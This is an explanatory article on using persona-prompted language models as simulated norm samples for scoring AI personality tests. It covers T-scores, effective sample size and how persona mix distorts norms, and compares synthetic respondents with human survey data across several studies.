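# Simulated personas as norm samples for AI personality tests

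## What is a norm sample, and why would anyone simulate one for an AI?

A norm sample is a group of people who have taken a test and whose scores psychologists use to interpret the scores of later test-takers. Personality questionnaires depend on such samples because their scores have no natural unit. Researchers now give these questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and need a group to compare a model with. One proposal is to simulate the group. A developer writes many personas, each a description of a person or character placed in a prompt, and has a model answer the questionnaire as each one. Each persona counts as one test-taker, called a simulated respondent. Researchers usually want to interpret the score of the default persona, the assistant character a model shows when nobody has assigned it another.

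### Norm-referenced scoring

Most personality questionnaires consist of short statements such as "I am the life of the party", which the test-taker rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer reverses the ratings of statements that describe the opposite of the trait, then averages the ratings for each trait to get a raw score. Someone with a raw score of 3.9 on extraversion has mostly agreed with extraverted statements, but may be no more extraverted than most people.

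The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of questionnaire items, sets no fixed score above which a person counts as an extravert. It suggests taking a sample of people, usually of the same sex and a similar age, and computing the mean and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean. Anyone within half an SD of the mean is average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 38% of people fall in that band, with about 31% above it and 31% below.

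Three standard conversions express the same idea more finely. The z-score counts how many SDs a raw score X lies from the norm sample's mean M:

z = (X − M) / SD

The T-score rescales z so that the norm sample has a mean of 50 and an SD of 10:

T = 50 + 10z

The percentile rank is the share of the norm sample that scored lower, with half of any ties added:

percentile rank = 100 × (number below + ½ × number tied) / N

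*Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of university course slides, gives an example with 52 test-takers. Thirty-five of them scored below 31 and three scored exactly 31, so a score of 31 has a percentile rank of 100 × (35 + 1.5) / 52, or about 70. Percentile ranks exaggerate score differences near the middle of the scale. On a bell curve, one T-score point covers about four percentiles near the mean but about half of one at T = 70.

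All three conversions assume a sound norm sample, and test reviewers spend much of their effort checking it. The sample is meant to represent a wider group, the reference population. The *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025), the review standard of the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA), requires the two to be similar in characteristics such as age, gender and education. Under its criteria, fewer than 200 test-takers is too few for most purposes, and 1,000 or more is excellent. With 200, the standard error of the mean is 0.071 SD, or about 0.7 of a T-score point, and the error can matter much more at the extremes.

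Even a large norm sample can be drawn from the wrong population. The same applicant's T-score can differ by several points depending on whether the norms come from sales staff or truck drivers. IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* calls most published norms misleading because it is seldom obvious which population a group of test-takers belongs to. It recommends local norms instead, so a teacher who gives the test to a class would compare each student with that class.

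Some tests don't need a norm sample because they score against a fixed criterion. A candidate for a pilot's licence passes by meeting a set standard, however well the other candidates did. A personality test could work this way too, if research had linked its scores to outcomes. For an AI model, a tester might look for the agreeableness score above which models begin to endorse users' false statements, and use that as a cut-off. This would require a body of evidence about how models behave.

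### Why a model has no obvious comparison group

Giving a questionnaire to a thousand people produces a thousand profiles, but repeating it with a model's default persona adds little to the first profile. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a 60-item questionnaire, the BFI-2, 100 times, with the model's sampling setting random enough for its answers to vary. The BFI-2 measures the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality (or neuroticism) and open-mindedness. On 18 of the 60 items, all 100 recorded answers were identical.

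Newer models behave similarly. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tested nine models on seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Repeated profiles from one model were much more alike than profiles from different models. Given only the item answers from a completed set of questionnaires, a statistical classifier could identify the model more than 80% of the time.

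Repetition adds little even when a model is playing someone else, because a thousand runs under one prompt look more like one person retaking a test than like a thousand people taking it. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 9,000 persona scores on narrow traits, each from five runs of a short questionnaire with the items reshuffled. The five results were the same in 61% of cases and differed by at most a third of a point on the five-point scale in 78%, though one gap was as wide as 2.67 points.

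It is also unclear what population a model would belong to. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, but that many derive from a handful of originals, so they don't count as 4,500 independent test-takers. Researchers have not settled whether a model is an individual or a population. Some treat each model as one test-taker whose peers are other models. Others treat a single model as a distribution of possible answers, so the comparison group could lie within the model.

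### Four candidate reference groups

The most familiar norm sample is a group of people. For one of their questionnaires, Shao and colleagues used publicly available answers from 603,322 people, subtracting the human mean from each model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. They present the result only as a description and do not assume measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to a trait in the same way in both groups. Without measurement invariance, a model's 4.4 and a person's 4.4 may not reflect the same thing.

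A second option is to compare a model with other models. *MindShift* (2025) computes its T-scores from a population of language models, on the grounds that human and model averages differ fundamentally. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026), a fairness benchmark for models that handle both text and images, assigns personality labels using a method it calls "relative diagnosis".

If repeated runs of the model under test serve as the norm sample, the default persona's average becomes the norm mean, so the persona scores T = 50 whatever its character. The norm SD may also be close to zero.

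The remaining option is to have one model answer under many personas, which is appealing partly for practical reasons. A publisher of human norms has to recruit test-takers and often pay them, whereas a developer can pass EFPA's 1,000 mark by running the questionnaire a few hundred more times, and can repeat this for each new model version.

Personas also supply the variation that most statistics for checking a test require. A correlation between two scales is undefined if everyone has the same score on one of them. Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of reliability, depends on how much answers to different items vary together across test-takers. Sühr and colleagues had to leave their 18 constant items out of the analysis for this reason.

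Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used personas to get round the problem. They combined 50 short self-descriptions, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", with differently worded instructions and answer scales. This gave 1,250 response profiles per model, enough to compute reliability and to correlate one personality test with another. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) also states that it used persona prompting "to maximise response variability".

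Neither work set out to build norms, but a developer who has 1,250 scores with a mean and an SD can easily use them as a norm table. The amount of variation then matters more, because it directly affects T-scores, whereas a reliability check only needs enough variation to work with.

### One score against three groups

Suppose a default persona scores 4.4 out of 5 on agreeableness. All figures in this example are invented.

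| Reference group | Mean | SD | z | T | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.7 | 0.7 | +1.0 | 60 | high |
| Simulated respondents | 4.1 | 0.2 | +1.5 | 65 | very high |
| Other models | 4.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 40 | low |

The model's answers are the same in every row. If each group's scores were normally distributed, the model would be at about the 84th percentile of people, the 93rd of simulated respondents and the 16th of models.

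In the middle row, the default persona scores only 0.3 points above the average simulated respondent, compared with 0.7 above the average human, yet its T-score is higher because the simulated respondents' SD is so small. With the human SD of 0.7, the T-score would have been 54. The numbers are made up, but the general pattern is plausible because Shao and colleagues found that models mostly score higher than people on agreeableness, and within a narrower range.

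All three T-scores are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, so a developer who reports one has to make clear what it measures.

### What a simulated norm could claim to represent

With simulated respondents, that is harder than with humans or with other models, because a T-score of 65 could support two quite different claims.

One interpretation is that the simulated respondents stand for people. The T-score then estimates what a human norm sample would have given, and in the invented example it is five points too high. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes a line of social science research that makes the broader claim that persona-prompted models can substantially replace human samples.

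Only human data can support using simulated personas as a norm sample, and matching averages are weak evidence. Sühr and colleagues note that human averages on the Big Five lie close to the middle of the five-point scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one reference sample. Questionnaires also mix statements that indicate a trait with statements that indicate its opposite, which are reverse-scored. A model that always picks "agree" therefore scores 4 on half the items of a balanced scale and 2 on the other half. Its average of 3 falls within the human range even though its answers don't depend on what the items say.

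A better case would show that simulated respondents also vary as much as people do, and that the same items correlate in both groups. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) applies a similar standard, testing synthetic respondents on their factor structure (how items cluster into traits) and on how those traits relate to other measures, whereas earlier work looked at trait averages. However, it also replaces written personas with a numerical input trained to fit human trait scores, so a good result there would not carry over to ordinary persona prompts.

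The other claim is that the simulated respondents represent the range of characters a model can play. A T-score of 65 for agreeableness then means the default persona is more agreeable than most of the characters in the set, and the score need not match any human figure. The difficulty is in choosing the personas. The American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* require norms to refer to "clearly described populations", and nobody has a census of the characters a language model can play. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* gave its personas high, medium or low levels of each Big Five trait at random and with equal probability. That is a reasonable way to get variety, but it means the researchers decided how many disagreeable characters there would be.

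Such decisions can change a score substantially. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer replaces a tenth of the personas with hostile characters who all score 2.0. The mean falls from 4.1 to 3.89, which on its own would make the default persona look more agreeable. But the SD rises from 0.2 to 0.66, so the default persona's T-score drops from 65 to 58. A developer who wants to claim that the personas map the model's range would need to show that the T-score stays similar with other defensible sets of personas.

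It would also help to know whether the characters show their traits outside the questionnaire, since a model told that it is disagreeable could simply tick the matching boxes. Serapio-García and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They used 104 trait adjectives to set a model's personality at nine levels, and the assigned traits also showed in the social media posts it wrote.

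## How are simulated respondents built and turned into norms?

To build a simulated norm sample, a developer has to choose the personas, the prompt and a way of reading the model's answers. Within-model norms come from one model's simulated respondents and are used to score that same model. Pooled-model norms combine simulated respondents from many models.

Norms are calculated from simulated respondents' scores in the same way as from people's scores. But the developer also decides what the simulated respondents are like, whereas a publisher of human norms recruits people whose personalities already exist.

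### Where the personas come from

Many personas consist of demographic facts. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, gave models details such as the age, gender, education, income and political identity of 85 real people. Such a prompt doesn't describe temperament, so the model has to infer, for example, how sociable a 60-year-old woman with a degree is likely to be.

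Both Serapio-García et al. and *MindShift* took short first-person self-descriptions from PersonaChat, a public dialogue dataset. These are mostly about jobs, pets, food and hobbies. Only a few mention personality, such as one whose speaker is "usually very shy".

Developers can also have a model write the personas. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026), in *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, had GPT-4 write 310 biographies, each with a name, age, occupation, interests and a few personality facts. They matched the biographies to the 2021 census of England and Wales only on occupation, using the main job categories. The ages ran from 18 to 60, and 200 of the biographies described men and 102 women, although the prompt had not asked for a gender. As a norm sample for adults in general, this group would have trouble meeting EFPA's requirement on age and gender.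 *The Personality Trap* (2026) documents other biases that personas written by models can have.

To build simulated police officers, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, drew each officer's age, education and marital status from a statistical model and assigned the officer one of eight archetypes, such as the Enforcer or the Reciprocator. They then had GPT-4.1 write a scene in the setting of a police memoir. The rest of the persona had to fit that scene.

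These officers took a situational judgment test instead of a questionnaire. Each item described a situation at work and offered six reasonable responses, one for each trait in HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility to traits resembling the Big Five. Their choices barely changed over five runs, so more runs would have added almost no information about the norm. The archetypes differed widely. Yost and colleagues report their results as z-scores, including −5.42 for the Avoider on honesty-humility. In any group of eight values, none can be more than about 2.6 SDs from the mean, so this score can't be the Avoider's position among the eight archetype averages. Readers would need to know which group's SD was used to interpret it as a norm score.

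The most direct method is to state each persona's traits in the prompt. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* combined assigned Big Five levels with demographic facts, and collected 2,500 completed questionnaires from each of nine models for each of two short scales. Mercer and colleagues describe earlier work that used real people's completed 60-item personality questionnaires as personas. Profiles generated from published human means, SDs and correlations gave very similar results. Stating the traits guarantees variety, but a developer who puts human means and SDs into the prompts can at best get the same figures back.

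### From prompt to score

The prompt has to tell the model to answer as the persona, present an item and explain the answer scale. Serapio-García and colleagues explicitly instructed the model to respond in a way that matched the description. *MindShift* instead uses a passage for the model to complete. The passage opens with a first-person description and quotes a statement from the test, then stops where the next word should be "true" or "false". This format also works for base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions.

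The developer then chooses whether to present items one at a time or several together. Both of these works gave every item in a fresh prompt, so item order could not affect the answers. But a human test-taker sees the whole questionnaire and may try to answer consistently. When a model sees one item at a time, only the persona connects its answers. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tried to get closer to human test conditions by shuffling a 44-item questionnaire and presenting 17 to 27 items at once.

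Researchers also read a model's answers in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options, such as "1" to "5", and recorded the most likely one. *MindShift* had the model generate a few words with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between the average scores from generated answers and those from probabilities. This suggests that the choice of method matters little for the norm mean, but T-scores also depend on the SD. Recording only the most likely option gives the same score to a persona that barely prefers "agree" to "neutral" and one that almost always agrees. This loss of detail may contribute to variance compression, the tendency of simulated respondents to differ from one another less than people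 do.

Some simulated respondents refuse to answer or give incomplete answers, and others are blocked by content filters. Mercer and colleagues dropped one adjective from their study because a content filter blocked 225 of the 310 personas from rating it. Cummins excluded 267 of 21,420 simulated participants because of refusals or incomplete output. These losses are small, but they could still bias a norm if hostile or disturbed characters are the ones that trigger refusals, because removing them would make the remaining sample look more agreeable.

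Scoring then works the same way as it does for human respondents. The norm table needs only each trait's mean and SD, or the full list of scores if it includes percentiles.

### The 1,250-profile design

Much of this procedure goes back to Serapio-García and colleagues' 2023 work. They combined 50 self-descriptions with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale:

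50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 response profiles

Each of 18 models answered 419 items under every profile, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. The items came from two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and from tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. Because each model answered all the items under the same profiles, the researchers could check whether profiles with high agreeableness also had low aggression, as happens with people.

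The authors did not select the 50 descriptions to represent a population, although an appendix is titled "Simulating Population Variance Through Prompting". They also warn that they had "deterministically duplicated" the personas across prompts, so they considered the variation between profiles not random enough for a standard analysis of factor structure.

The same problem affects a norm. Each self-description appears 25 times with different wording around it, and those 25 profiles are not 25 independent test-takers. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

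N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of profiles per persona and ρ is the correlation between scores from the same persona. Suppose ρ is 0.5, an invented value. The 1,250 profiles then carry as much information about the mean as 1,250 / 13, or about 96, independent respondents. If the wording made no difference at all, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample would be 50. The standard error of the norm mean would be about 1.4 T-score points, compared with 0.3 for 1,250 independent people. A sample that appears to pass EFPA's 1,000 mark would fall well short of 200.

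The number of distinct personas is slightly below 50, because the published list includes two pairs of near-copies. A man called Tom who likes Italian food and a widowed photographer each appear twice, with their sentences in a different order.

If wording does change the answers, it causes a separate problem. Everyone in a human norm sample normally receives the same form, so the SD reflects differences between people, plus some error. In a sample that crosses personas with wordings, the SD also includes the effect of the wordings. Huang and colleagues' results give an idea of how large that effect can be. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo without personas in 2,500 settings, varying the instructions, item phrasing, language, answer labels and answer order. The SDs on the Big Five were 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 in a human sample. These changes alone therefore produced roughly a fifth to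 a quarter of the human variance (the square of the SD).

Their settings varied much more than Serapio-García and colleagues' because they included ten languages. About 3% of the results were outliers, nearly all from particular combinations of language, numbering and answer order. Including these outliers in a norm table would mean counting formatting errors as unusual personalities. The simplest precaution is to give all personas the same wording, then repeat the whole sample with another wording and check whether the norms change.

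Serapio-García and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Its abstract again covers 18 models and describes the method as a way to validate and shape personality scores, without mentioning norms.

### Norms from 41 models

*MindShift*, from December 2025, computes norms. It adapts the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 statements that people mark true or false. The authors kept 15 scales that measure problems such as anxiety, depression, cynicism and low self-esteem, out of the inventory's 82. They added three validity scales, which help detect people who answer carelessly or try to look good.

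Each model first answered as 100 PersonaChat characters. The researchers then wrote 45 psychological descriptions, three for each of the 15 problem scales. One describes the opposite of the problem, one a mild form and one a strong form. For depression, the opposite is a cheerful optimist and the strong form is a tearful pessimist with suicidal thoughts. Adding each description to each character gives 4,500 more simulated respondents per model, for a total of 4,600.

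The T-scores are based on each scale's mean and SD across the pooled results of 41 language models. A high T-score on depression is therefore high relative to this pool, not relative to people or default personas.

The paper does not itemise the 135,000 "different answers" in its norm sample, so a reader cannot reconstruct the sample. It says the answers come from personas with and without the added descriptions. These must be completed tests, because one model's 4,500 tests already contain far more than 135,000 answers to single statements. But 41 models with 4,600 tests each would give 188,600 tests. The total equals 30 × 4,500, which would fit 30 models and only the personas with added descriptions, but the paper's results for the added descriptions cover 29 models.

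On either count, characters with an added description make up at least 98% of the pool. Two-thirds of the descriptions give the character a mild or strong form of a problem. Descriptions written for one scale also affect scores on others. For example, the strong description for anxiety includes low self-esteem, while the one for a person without anxiety describes someone self-centred, rude and cynical.

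The pool probably has a higher average on many problem scales than the plain characters alone would have. The published scores are consistent with this, since most models have a depression T-score below 50 when they answer as the 100 plain characters. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, scores 41. Training may have made these models cheerful, but a norm sample with many troubled characters would also produce low scores, and it is not possible to tell from the T-scores which explanation is right.

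Models also differed widely in how far the added descriptions moved their scores. *MindShift*'s overall index of this effect ranged from 0.80 to 5.56 across models. The more responsive models contribute more of the extreme scores and so have more influence on the pooled SD.

Cronbach's alpha, used to check the quality of the answers, was around 0.8 for most models, similar to human results. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time, and the paper reports excluding it as invalid, although it still has a row among the T-scores. These checks show whether a model's answers are consistent, but not whether the pool is a suitable comparison group.

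Reusing the norms has two further limits. The published T-scores describe each model's average across 100 characters, so they don't show how the model's default persona compares with the pool. The models in the results are also older open-weight ones such as Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, so a developer scoring a current model would be comparing it with earlier generations.

### How the mix of personas sets the norm

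A simplified example with invented figures shows how much the added descriptions can matter. Half the personas in a pool are neutral, with a mean raw score of 10 and an SD of 2. The other half have a description that raises their scores, giving them a mean of 20 and the same SD. The pool's mean is 15, and its SD is much larger than 2 because the two halves' means are far apart.

The law of total variance gives the exact figure:

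total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

To see why, call a respondent's score X, the mean of that respondent's group m, and the mean of the whole pool M. The respondent's distance from the pool mean has two parts:

X − M = (X − m) + (m − M)

Squaring both sides gives

(X − M)² = (X − m)² + (m − M)² + 2(X − m)(m − M)

Averaging over everyone in the pool turns the left side into the total variance. The first term on the right becomes the average variance within groups, and the second becomes the variance of the group means. The last term averages to zero, because m − M is the same for everyone in a group and the differences X − m within each group add up to zero.

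In the example, the variance within each group is 2² = 4. The group means are each 5 points from the pool mean, so the variance between groups is 5² = 25. The total variance is 29, so the SD is √29, or about 5.4. The developer's decision to include two kinds of persona accounts for 25/29 of the variance, or 86%.

Now suppose a model's default persona has a raw score of 14. Against the neutral personas alone, it is two SDs above the mean:

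T = 50 + 10 × (14 − 10) / 2 = 70

Against the whole pool, it is slightly below average:

T = 50 + 10 × (14 − 15) / 5.4 = 48

As with the hostile characters in the earlier example, a small share of pushed personas is enough to move the score a long way. These further cases are also invented:

| Share of personas pushed high | Pool mean | Pool SD | T-score for a raw 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 2.0 | 70 |
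| 10% | 11 | 3.6 | 58 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 4.8 | 53 |
| 50% | 15 | 5.4 | 48 |

The last row is also misleading because a T-score near 50 normally means that a score is typical, but hardly anyone in this pool scores near 15. If each half follows a bell curve, only about 2% of the respondents score between 14 and 16. The two humps would be visible in a histogram but not in a norm table that gives only a mean and SD.

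Personas with stated trait levels can produce an effect of this size. When Serapio-García and colleagues raised the stated level from the lowest of nine to the highest, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by 3.67 points on average, out of a possible 4. A pool split evenly between the lowest and highest levels would have an SD of at least about 1.8. If all nine levels were equally common and evenly spaced, the SD would still be about 1.2. The human SDs that Huang and colleagues cite are 0.7 to 0.9. A score 0.7 points above the mean would convert to T = 60 with a human SD of 0.7, but only 56 with the nine-level pool and 54 with the two-level pool.

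A developer can reduce this problem by publishing separate norms for neutral and pushed personas. For *MindShift*, that would mean computing the mean and SD from the neutral personas alone and reporting the resulting T-scores beside the pooled ones. A developer can also weight each type of persona by its share of the reference population, but only if those shares are known, as they are for occupations in a census.

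### How far defensible choices move the results

The mix of personas can also change unintentionally. Mercer and colleagues repeated their study with a second set of GPT-4 biographies. The prompt was similar but asked for a "profession" instead of an "occupation", and GPT-4 wrote the biographies in batches, without matching them to the census. The number of different occupations fell from 272 to 83, and the sample included 20 architects and 20 entrepreneurs. The personality facts were also milder, with weaknesses such as bad time management.

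In each study, the personas rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. Every persona gave the same rating to seven adjectives in the first set and to 44 in the second, including "dishonest" and "malicious". The SD for these adjectives is zero, so their T-scores are undefined. The adjectives also grouped into traits differently in the second set. The two sets differed in several ways, so the change of one word can't explain all of these differences, but both sets came from the same model and similar-looking prompts.

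Cummins measured the effect of such choices more systematically. He simulated the 85 people described earlier with nine models, several temperature or reasoning settings, three amounts of demographic detail, and three ways of presenting the items. This made 252 configurations. Each simulated participant completed a six-item scale on belief in a just world and a two-item scale on gut feelings towards two ethnic groups.

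The result most relevant to norms is how closely the simulated scores matched the human distribution. Cummins measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount scores would have to move to turn the simulated distribution into the human one. On the just-world scale, which runs from 6 to 36, the average distance was equivalent to almost 6 points, with a 95% interval across configurations of about 1 to 11 points. Two samples drawn from the human data differed by about 1 point. The best configurations therefore came close to the human distribution, but others would have produced a norm that was far off.

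The correlation between the two scales varied even more. It was 0.26 among the people and ranged from −0.26 to 0.71 in the simulations. The most accurate configuration, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. The same model gave −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. With only 85 participants, some of this variation is probably noise, and the human correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. But noise of that size could not plausibly explain the full range.

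Cummins found that how well a configuration matched the human distribution on one scale had almost no relation to how well it did on the other (r = 0.12). This gives developers little reason to pick the best configuration on one trait and use it for the rest. Some configurations also produced identical answers for every simulated participant, mostly those with the temperature at zero and no demographic details.

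The study covers only two short scales, neither of them a Big Five test, so its figures don't transfer directly to personality norms, but its remedies do. Cummins recommends registering the chosen configuration in advance and plotting the result under every reasonable alternative, a plot called a specification curve. For a simulated norm, the plotted result would be the default persona's T-score. If, hypothetically, that score ranged from 45 to 65 across configurations, a developer who published only a 58 would be reporting one arbitrary point in that range.

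## Do simulated respondents match the people they are meant to represent?

Cummins could check his simulations against real answers from the people he simulated. Most comparisons of this kind use political and social surveys, and fewer use personality questionnaires.

### The original claim

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which a model prompted with personas reproduces the answer patterns of the matching human groups. They argued that a language model doesn't have a single slant. It has learned from text by many kinds of people, so a description of a particular kind of person should bring out the attitudes that such people hold. They proposed four criteria:

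- **Social science Turing test:** readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- **Backward continuity:** readers can work out from an answer what kind of person the prompt described.
- **Forward continuity:** the answer follows naturally from the prompt in content, tone and form.
- **Pattern correspondence:** attitudes, demographic facts and behaviour relate to one another as they do in human data.

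A model could meet the first three criteria by writing convincing individual answers. Only pattern correspondence requires comparing whole data sets, so it is the criterion closest to what a norm sample needs.

In one test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories based on participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, and had it predict each person's vote. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of such work, the predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94 in data from 2012 to 2020, but failed for independents. These are tetrachoric correlations, which assume that a continuous scale underlies each two-way choice, and they are usually higher than ordinary correlations. The backstories also included party and ideology, which strongly predict how an American votes, much better than any demographic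 fact predicts extraversion.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo on questions closer in form to a personality scale. The model adopted personas with set demographic and political characteristics and rated its feelings towards social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to those of ANES participants, but the ratings varied less and related differently to the personas' characteristics. The researchers ran the same regressions on both data sets to estimate, for example, how a rating changes with age when other characteristics stay the same. *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48% of the coefficients were wrong and 32% of signs were reversed. The same prompt also gave different results a few months later, so norms computed this way could go out of date even if the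 method stayed the same.

### What a norm table needs

Researchers compare simulated and human answers at three levels, and a norm table does not require a match at all of them. The levels are the average of the whole sample, the averages of groups such as women or people over 60, and the answers of individual people.

A norm sample doesn't need to be accurate about individuals, because norms don't record who got which score. If 1,000 simulated respondents had the same scores as 1,000 real people, but shuffled at random, the persona of a shy accountant might have the score of the most outgoing person in the sample. The simulation would be useless for predicting anyone's answers, but the mean, the SD and every percentile would be correct.

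Individual accuracy also doesn't guarantee good norms. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 US adults, and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, personas built from demographic facts matched the real person's answer 60.4% of the time. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3% of the time, but the SD would be zero, so the answers could not serve as norms.

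Group averages matter if a developer publishes separate norms by sex or age, as IPIP suggests. They also matter when a developer reweights the personas to match a census, because errors that cancelled out in the original mix may no longer cancel out.

Every norm table needs the right distribution of scores, and for a personality test this means scale scores, each of which averages several items. Matching the answers to each item separately isn't enough. Suppose a scale has k items, each with standard deviation s, and the average correlation between items is r. The variance of the average is

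(1/k²) × (k × s² + k(k − 1) × r × s²)

The first term in the second bracket comes from the items themselves and the second from the way they vary together. Simplifying and taking the square root gives

SD of the scale score = s × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

In an invented example, a scale averages ten items with s = 1, and the default persona scores 0.6 points above the norm mean. If people's answers correlate at 0.3 between items, the SD of their scale scores is 0.61 and the persona's T-score is 60. If simulated respondents choose each answer exactly as often as people do, but their answers to different items are uncorrelated, the SD falls to 0.32 and the T-score rises to 69. If their answers correlate too strongly, at 0.5, the T-score is 58. Real simulations tend to make the correlations too strong, since Park and colleagues found that items were over-correlated when the model was given only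 demographic facts.

### Overall averages

The simplest requirement is that simulated respondents give the same mean answer as the people they represent. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with digital twins, personas each built from detailed data about one real person. Each twin drew on that person's answers to more than 500 questions, 279 of them from personality tests. The researchers then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The twins answered the same questions as the people. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or the likelihood of applying for a job.

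On average, the twins' mean differed from the human mean by 0.35 human SDs. The difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. In a norm table with the correct SD, an error of that size in the mean would move every T-score by 3.5 points. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins estimated a human average about as well as a random sample of ten people would. More twins would not help much, because a larger sample reduces random error but not consistent bias. However, these outcomes were mostly unfamiliar attitudes and choices, and a well-known personality questionnaire may be easier for the twins to answer as people do.

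In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) also used digital twins, which they compared with high-quality opinion polls. They conclude that the twins estimate the public mood poorly. Part of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that nearly all simulated respondents give the same answer to some questions. An item that nearly everyone answers the same way adds almost nothing to the spread of scores on a scale.

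### Group averages

Errors in group averages can be much larger than the error in the overall average. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, compared simulated answers with one of its own polls. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, it reports that the simulation missed overall approval of Donald Trump by about four percentage points. Among Black and Hispanic respondents the average error was roughly 15 points, and in some small subgroups it reached 30. Smith and colleagues also found especially large errors for Black adults and for Republicans.

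*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) reports a broader test, which compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven topics from health to values. The models answered as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer, a method that assumes no group differences but requires a human survey to supply the average.

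The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They understated some differences between groups and exaggerated others, depending on the topic, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. The errors also varied between models, and sometimes went in opposite directions for the same group and question. A developer therefore can't fix simulated group norms with one general correction, or assume that a correction for one model will work for another.

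### Individuals and whole answer profiles

Peng and colleagues also compared each twin with its own human counterpart. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a share of the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. They repeated the test with less information in the prompt:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
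|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive given that random answers reach 0.629. Using the full set of answers instead of only the 14 demographic facts raised the correlation but did not significantly improve accuracy. At a correlation of about 0.2, a twin's position among the twins only weakly predicts the person's position among people.

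Norms can still be accurate when individual matches are this weak, but there is one less reason to trust them. If every simulated respondent closely matched a real person, the distribution would automatically be right. Without such close matches, a developer has to check the distribution directly.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare whole sets of respondents without pairing them up. They treat all of a respondent's answers to 100 questions as one point and measure how far each real person is from the nearest simulated respondent. Because even two samples of real people don't match perfectly, they divide by the equivalent distance between real people:

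respondent coverage gap = (95th percentile of distances from people to their nearest simulated respondent) / (95th percentile of distances from people to their nearest other person)

A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the human population as well as another human sample would. The researchers used two US surveys, the World Values Survey and ANES. They divided people into hundreds of overlapping demographic groups, such as women in their thirties, and had six models generate 100 respondents for each group. They also built comparison samples with simple statistical methods. One drew each answer independently, based on how often real people in the group chose it. Another, a Gaussian copula, also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions.

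| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Same models, answer frequencies corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than a method that treats each of a person's answers as independent of the others. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the statistical methods had access to the real answers and the models did not. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answer frequencies to match the human ones, the models did better than the independent method but still worse than the copula. Stronger models, more reasoning and a longer answer history in the prompt often narrowed the gap, but none of these settings beat the copula.

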